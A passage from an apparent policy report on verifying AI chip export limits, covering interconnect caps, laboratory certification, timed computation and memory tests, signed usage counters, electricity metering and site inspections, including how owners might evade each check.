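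Switch identifiers could also help reveal undeclared chips. Suppose each switch signed a list of the GPUs attached to it. If a switch listed eight and only seven sent reports, the verifier would know that one was missing. This would work only for GPUs on the same switches, which means eight in an ordinary server and up to 72 in NVIDIA's larger racks, so it would not reveal undeclared servers on other switches.

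The identifiers also leave out the speed of the links. NVIDIA's one-line definition doesn't make clear whether the list has one entry per switch or one per link. If it has one per switch, an H100 and an H800 in similar servers would produce lists of the same length, although the H100 has more than twice the NVLink bandwidth. The claim also doesn't cover PCIe or network cards. Because the claim is optional, a missing list might mean that the GPU has no switches or that the software didn't report them. A rule that depends on the list would have to require it.

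### Proposals to restrict links

Despite the A800, researchers have continued to consider limits on links between chips, because they might allow exports of powerful chips that nobody could combine into a large training cluster. In 2024, RAND, an American think tank, described one version called "fixed set", in which a group of chips, or pod, can communicate at full speed with one another but not with chips outside the group. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a cap on links that could apply to a chip's total bandwidth or to the number of chips that work together.

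An owner who wants to get around any of these settings will try to send the blocked traffic through the host computer or a network card.

| Restriction | What must be locked | If traffic goes through the host or network card |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pod, direct links only | The list of permitted chips | An ordinary cluster still works |
| Fixed pod with slow outside connections | That list, and the maximum rate of every other port | Still slow, though some training methods need little bandwidth |
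| Cap on total bandwidth | The maximum combined rate of all ports | The cap still counts it |
| Cap on the number of chips | The largest permitted group | The chip can't tell how many others are involved |

The first version, which locks only the direct links between GPUs, fails. NVLink in a standard Hopper server already connects only the eight GPUs inside it, and traffic to other GPUs goes over network cards. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s made up 256 of these eight-GPU groups, so the lock would have permitted the entire training run.

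A fixed pod also needs a limit on the PCIe port, since data from a network card reaches the GPU through that port. In NVIDIA's Grace-based systems, the GPU also has a 900 GB/s link to its main processor, and that link would need the same limit.

Suppose each pod has 16 H200s, enough to hold a 70-billion-parameter model for training, and a developer wants to train one such model across many pods. Each pod keeps a full copy and exchanges gradients with the others after every step, which means sending about 280 GB. If each pod can send only 1 GB/s in total to the outside, the exchange takes 280 seconds. With 30 seconds of arithmetic per step, the run slows to about a tenth of its normal speed.

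But developers don't have to combine gradients at every step. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results occasionally. In a test with eight groups, it cut communication 500-fold and produced a model as good as one trained normally. The models in the test were tiny by current standards, with at most 400 million parameters. If the same reduction held for the 70-billion-parameter run, each pod would need to send only 0.56 GB per step on average, which would take about half a second at the 1 GB/s limit.

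To slow that method down, the limit for a whole pod would have to be below about 19 megabytes per second. Some customers could tolerate this, because a pod that generates 50,000 tokens per second sends out only about 0.2 megabytes per second of text. Loading a new 70 GB model would take an hour. Other uses would suffer badly. Zhao and colleagues note that systems serving long conversations may move tens of gigabytes per second between the host's memory and the GPU, because they store the model's intermediate results in the host's memory for later use. A pod with such a low limit would have to keep everything in its own memory.

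The ordinary settings of a PCIe port can't slow traffic enough to enforce the pod's limit. Even a single lane at the original PCIe speed carries 250 megabytes per second. Each chip's share of the limit would be about 1.2 megabytes per second, because all 16 chips could bring in outside data and pass it around the pod over their fast links. Firmware on the GPU would therefore have to slow the traffic further. The verifier would need signed values for the limit and the list of pod members, and rollback protection for the firmware that enforces both. When a GPU failed, someone, probably the manufacturer, would have to authorise a new list.

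A cap on total bandwidth is harder to evade by rerouting, because traffic through the host counts toward the same limit as traffic over NVLink. The 2022 rule added up all inputs and outputs for the same reason. But the right cap is hard to choose. At 10 GB/s, or 5 GB/s each way, training could continue at close to full speed in the 70-billion-parameter example, since pipeline parallelism needs about 0.4 GB/s for activations, plus roughly 1.2 GB/s to combine gradients between copies of the model. The same cap would limit DeepSeek-V3 to about seven tokens per second for each user, according to Zhao and colleagues' formula. An exporter would have trouble selling such a chip to anyone who wanted to run large models, and a determined developer could still train on it.

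A cap on the number of chips is closest to what a regulator cares about, but a single chip can't enforce it well. A GPU can authenticate the chips on its direct links and refuse any beyond the cap. It can also limit how much data comes in from the host, but it can't reliably identify where that data came from, because gradients from a thousand other GPUs look like any other block of numbers. Requiring signatures on all incoming data wouldn't solve this, since the GPU must accept training data and programs from its owner, who could hide gradients among them.

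Enforcing a count would therefore take equipment that can monitor more of the traffic. Network cards and switches could refuse connections beyond an approved group, but to prevent the owner from replacing them with ordinary ones, the GPU would have to work only with an approved card. James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design in 2025, in which a separate secure processor monitors how the accelerator is used, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. That design would require new hardware, whereas a signed link count or PCIe limit might need only new firmware.

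## Checking signed settings against observed performance

If an H100's signed report gave a maximum matrix clock of 915 MHz, the chip should never perform more than about 495 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A verifier who measured 700 trillion would know something was wrong, even if the signature was valid. Checks like this don't rely on the chip's keys or firmware, so they can expose errors that attestation would miss. They are easiest before export, when the owner doesn't yet have the chip.

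### Laboratory tests before export

Under the January 2026 rule for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a US laboratory to certify every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity are "at or below" the figures in the licence application. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in the exporter or the buyer, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time. BIS described the testing as covering "performance and security" when it announced the rule, but the rule doesn't list any security features to test.

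The laboratory may test a representative sample of its own choosing. If a share *f* of a large shipment exceeds the stated figures, a random sample of *n* chips will include at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^{n}$$

If 1% of the chips are too fast, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are, the laboratory needs a sample of nearly 3,000 for the same chance. BIS approved more than 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). If they went out in shipments of 10,000, taking 299 from each would mean testing about 26,000 chips. Laboratories have probably tested far fewer, since the head of BIS told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping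 powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

Large samples mainly help to find a few odd chips, like the A100 boards with 124 working units. If a whole model exceeded its stated TPP, one chip would be enough to reveal it, provided the laboratory could get the chip to run at full speed. TPP is a theoretical peak that real programs only partly reach, so besides running a benchmark, the laboratory would have to count the compute units, check the rate for each number format and find the highest clock the chip accepts. Nobody can slow the chip down while the laboratory has it, but the rule doesn't specify which firmware the chip should run. A chip could therefore pass because its firmware limits its speed, and a later release could remove the limit, as happened with the RTX 3060's mining limit.

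Because the rule doesn't require a second test, a year-old certificate would still be good evidence of a fused limit but not of a firmware limit. The laboratory could keep its results useful for longer by saving a signed report from each chip it tests. If another chip of the same model later signed the same firmware hashes, a verifier would have good reason to think the tested maximums still applied.

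### Timed computation tests

Once a chip is in use, a verifier can send it a calculation and time the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studies several such tests for cases where neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. One uses the matrix hardware that does most of the computation in AI training. The verifier sends a nonce, as in attestation, and the GPU generates two large matrices from it and multiplies them.

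On an H100, Monfared and colleagues used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. One multiplication takes

$$2 \times 32{,}768^{3} \approx 7.04 \times 10^{13}$$

operations, or 0.071 seconds at the chip's peak rate. Internet delays can be longer than that, so suppose the verifier asks for 100 multiplications in a row, each using the result of the one before. A full-speed H100 needs at least 7.1 seconds. One with its clock capped at half speed needs at least 14.2.

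A timed test can disprove a claimed maximum speed but can't confirm one. If a correct answer arrives after 10 seconds, the hardware did at least 704 trillion operations per second. A chip capped at 915 MHz, half its full speed, can't do that, so a signed maximum of 915 MHz would be wrong. If the answer takes 15 seconds, the verifier can't tell whether the chip is capped or the owner finished in 10 seconds and waited five more. Network delays don't change what the test can show, because they only make the chip look slower.

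Checking the answer takes much less work than producing it. To check a claimed product *C* of *A* and *B* with Freivalds' algorithm, the verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and tests whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. A wrong product passes at most half the time. Monfared and colleagues repeat the check five times, which lowers that limit to 1 in 32 and takes about 1/2,200 of the arithmetic of the full multiplication. The verifier also has to allow for small rounding errors, or avoid them by setting the problem in whole-number arithmetic.

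Their version of the test is less precise than the example above because its running time depends partly on luck. The GPU multiplies new pairs of matrices until a hash of the result falls below a target, so some puzzles take much longer than others. They recommend timing at least 20 solutions, but the average of 20 still has a typical error of about 22%. That is usually precise enough to tell full speed from half speed, but far too coarse to detect a clock that is 5% too fast. Timing a fixed number of multiplications would give more consistent results.

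The timing also depends on what hardware produced the answer, which may not be the chip being tested. An owner could make one slow chip look fast by sharing the work among eight GPUs. This hardly matters when the owner wants a chip to look slow, but it matters when a regulator wants evidence that the owner hasn't resold any chips. The regulator could challenge every registered chip at once. If 1,000 H100s are supposed to answer within 10 seconds, 500 can't do all the work in time.

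Older research used timing to detect altered software. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) had an A100 compute a checksum of the program that was computing it. The program keeps the whole chip busy, so extra instructions from an attacker would cause a measurable delay. But the verifier has to run on the same machine as the GPU and needs the GPU's core count and clock speed in advance. The method could therefore help check the software on a chip of known speed, but it cannot determine the speed.

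A timing test can show the maximum memory a chip has available for other work. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asked for a hash that required reading it. When the data was in the host's memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. An 80 GB chip that passes therefore has at most 20 GB free. An owner might try to cheat by keeping the data on a neighbouring GPU, which has a faster connection than the host's memory. Honest owners also lose the use of the 60 GB, so the test would best suit chips that are supposed to be idle.

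### A map of the chip's memory delays

Customers who rent a GPU often can't get a signed report or administrator access, and may wonder whether they are getting the model they paid for. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, offer them a program that measures how many clock cycles each compute unit takes to read from different parts of memory. The delays depend on the chip's internal layout, so together they form a kind of map. They ran it on five rented GPUs and used three of them to compare generations:

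| GPU | Compute units found | Layout | Extra delay across the divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | Undivided | None |
| H200 | 132 | Two groups of 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | Two groups of 74, one on each die | 30 cycles |

The maps were stable. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090 fully loaded for six hours and mapped it about once a minute. The delay for a typical compute unit varied by 0.09 cycles, less than 1/300 of the difference in delay between the B200's two dies.

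Alpay and Alpay also tested whether the maps could identify individual chips. Using only the shape of each unit's delays, a simple classifier assigned all 358 compute units of an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000 to the right chip. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 units. A regulator trying to count 758 H200s would need to know whether the maps can distinguish chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay didn't test this, and rely on earlier research for evidence that such chips can differ measurably.

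The count of compute units may be more useful for governance. It would distinguish an H20 from an H100, which has far more units. An owner could hide some units from the program, for instance by partitioning the chip, but making a missing unit respond would be much harder. So the count, like a timed answer, is best treated as a minimum. The map is a poor test of clock speed because it measures delays in cycles, not seconds.

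Alpay and Alpay put the results in a small certificate that a verifier can check without a GPU. It contains hashes of the program, its settings and the measurements, along with evidence of the chip's location. For the B200, 168 internet probes placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the certificate doesn't prove the firmware is genuine, that a host can refuse to run the program, and that a manufacturer's attestation is stronger where it exists.

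The certificate is also weaker if the chip's owner is under suspicion. In the cloud example, the customer runs the program and has no reason to falsify the results, but an owner could submit recorded or invented delays with matching hashes. A regulator would have to run the program itself, perhaps by renting GPUs anonymously. This would also make timed tests more useful, because a cloud company that falsely claimed a half-speed cap wouldn't know which customer was the regulator and would have to slow every customer down to avoid being caught.

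### Counting what a chip has done

These tests show what a chip can do, but not how much it is used. A GPU that passes a speed test at noon may be idle for the rest of the day. Export rules mostly concern capability, but a limit on training also concerns use, which a regulator needs different evidence to check.

GPUs already count some of their own activity. Ansari lists counters on the H100 for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power, but notes that NVIDIA designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. According to Monfared and colleagues, an owner who controls the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could instead take these measurements in a protected area and sign them with its own key.

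A signed running total of clock cycles would be particularly useful, because it would catch an owner who lowers the clock just before each report. Suppose the agreed maximum for an H100 is 915 MHz. Over a day, the count can rise by at most

$$86{,}400 \times (915 \times 10^{6}) \approx 7.9 \times 10^{13}$$

An owner who ran the chip at 1,830 MHz for 23 hours and at 915 MHz for the last hour would reach 1.55 × 10¹⁴ cycles, nearly twice the allowance. Swapping the board's clock crystal to speed up the chip wouldn't help the owner, because the verifier would time the interval between reports with its own clock. Multiplying the cycle count by the number of compute units and their operations per cycle would also give the most arithmetic the chip could have done. The count would have to survive restarts, and the owner must not be able to reset it.

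Ansari says governance-grade metering still needs research and development. A design by James Petrie would put about 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. When Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026, nobody had published a working prototype of on-chip metering.

### How far electricity use limits computation

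Data centres already meter their electricity, and a reading doesn't depend on anything the chips sign. To turn it into an estimate of computation, a verifier can use

$$C = E \times s \times e$$

where *E* is the energy in joules, *s* is the share that reaches the GPUs and *e* is the number of useful operations per joule.

The earlier 90-day training run on 758 H200s makes a good test case because the answer is known, about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each GPU draws 700 watts and the GPUs account for 60% of the site's electricity, the site uses about 1,910 megawatt-hours, or 6.9 × 10¹² joules. A verifier who had only the meter reading would have to guess the other two values:

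| Estimate | Share reaching the GPUs | Useful operations per joule | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (30% utilisation) | 50% | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Middle (40% utilisation) | 60% | 5.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| High (50% utilisation) | 70% | 7.1 × 10¹¹ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Ceiling | 90% | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

With these assumptions, the plausible range is from 37% below the true figure to 46% above it. The ceiling is six times the true figure because it assumes that the GPUs spend every cycle on useful arithmetic and run at half power, where they could keep up to 79% of their speed and so do more arithmetic per joule. With 8-bit arithmetic, the ceiling would double.

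If the verifier knows that the site has only 758 H200s, their number and peak rate already limit the total to about 5.8 × 10²⁴, so the electricity ceiling adds nothing. But the meter also measures power used by undeclared chips. If another 758 H200s were training on the same meter, the reading would roughly double, and the verifier would have good reason to inspect the site.

A big advantage of metering electricity over running timed tests is that low electricity use is harder to fake. An owner can delay an answer to look slow, but a site that really uses little electricity can't be doing much computation. To cheat, the owner would have to bring in power that bypasses the meter, such as from a second line or a generator. The meter could also help catch a false speed cap. A GPU at half its normal clock should need far less than full power for the same kind of work, so if a site claimed half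 speed but still drew full power, there would be reason to doubt the claim.

A high reading is much weaker evidence. Ansari points out that electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or other heavy computing, and knows of no published study of its false-alarm rate. Combining several signals works better. Classifiers that use power, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that owners could disguise it by adding irrelevant calculations or splitting a job among several data centres.

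### Disclosure, false alarms and access

A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of which are training, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time on both training and other jobs. It will correctly flag 19 training jobs and wrongly flag 49 others, so about 72% of its alarms will be false. Timed tests can also fail for innocent reasons, such as poor cooling or a busy network, and Monfared and colleagues didn't estimate the tests' error rates. A single anomaly would therefore justify a second test but probably not a penalty.

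The checks can also reveal business information. When Monfared and colleagues ran language models on a GPU, larger models slowed its answers to the checks more, so response times give some indication of what else the chip is doing. Second-by-second counter readings would probably reveal when a developer starts a training run and how it organises the work. A monthly total would reveal much less and still be enough to check a limit on total computation. In the same tests, running puzzles continuously used more power and noticeably slowed the language models on the GPU, whereas the occasional memory test had almost no effect on either.

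The most reliable checks need access to the site. Someone has to confirm that every power line runs through a meter. An inspector could also pick GPUs at random and test them in a laboratory, which would give the best evidence of their maximum speed because the owner couldn't slow them down. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

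Checking performance also requires a site to inspect. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses. A laboratory's certificate for their chips could be accurate and still not show where the chips would end up. Access may be easier for larger buyers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that companies receiving the first H200s must keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside mainland China. Inspectors could therefore visit many of those chips without Beijing's permission, though they would still need the host country's.
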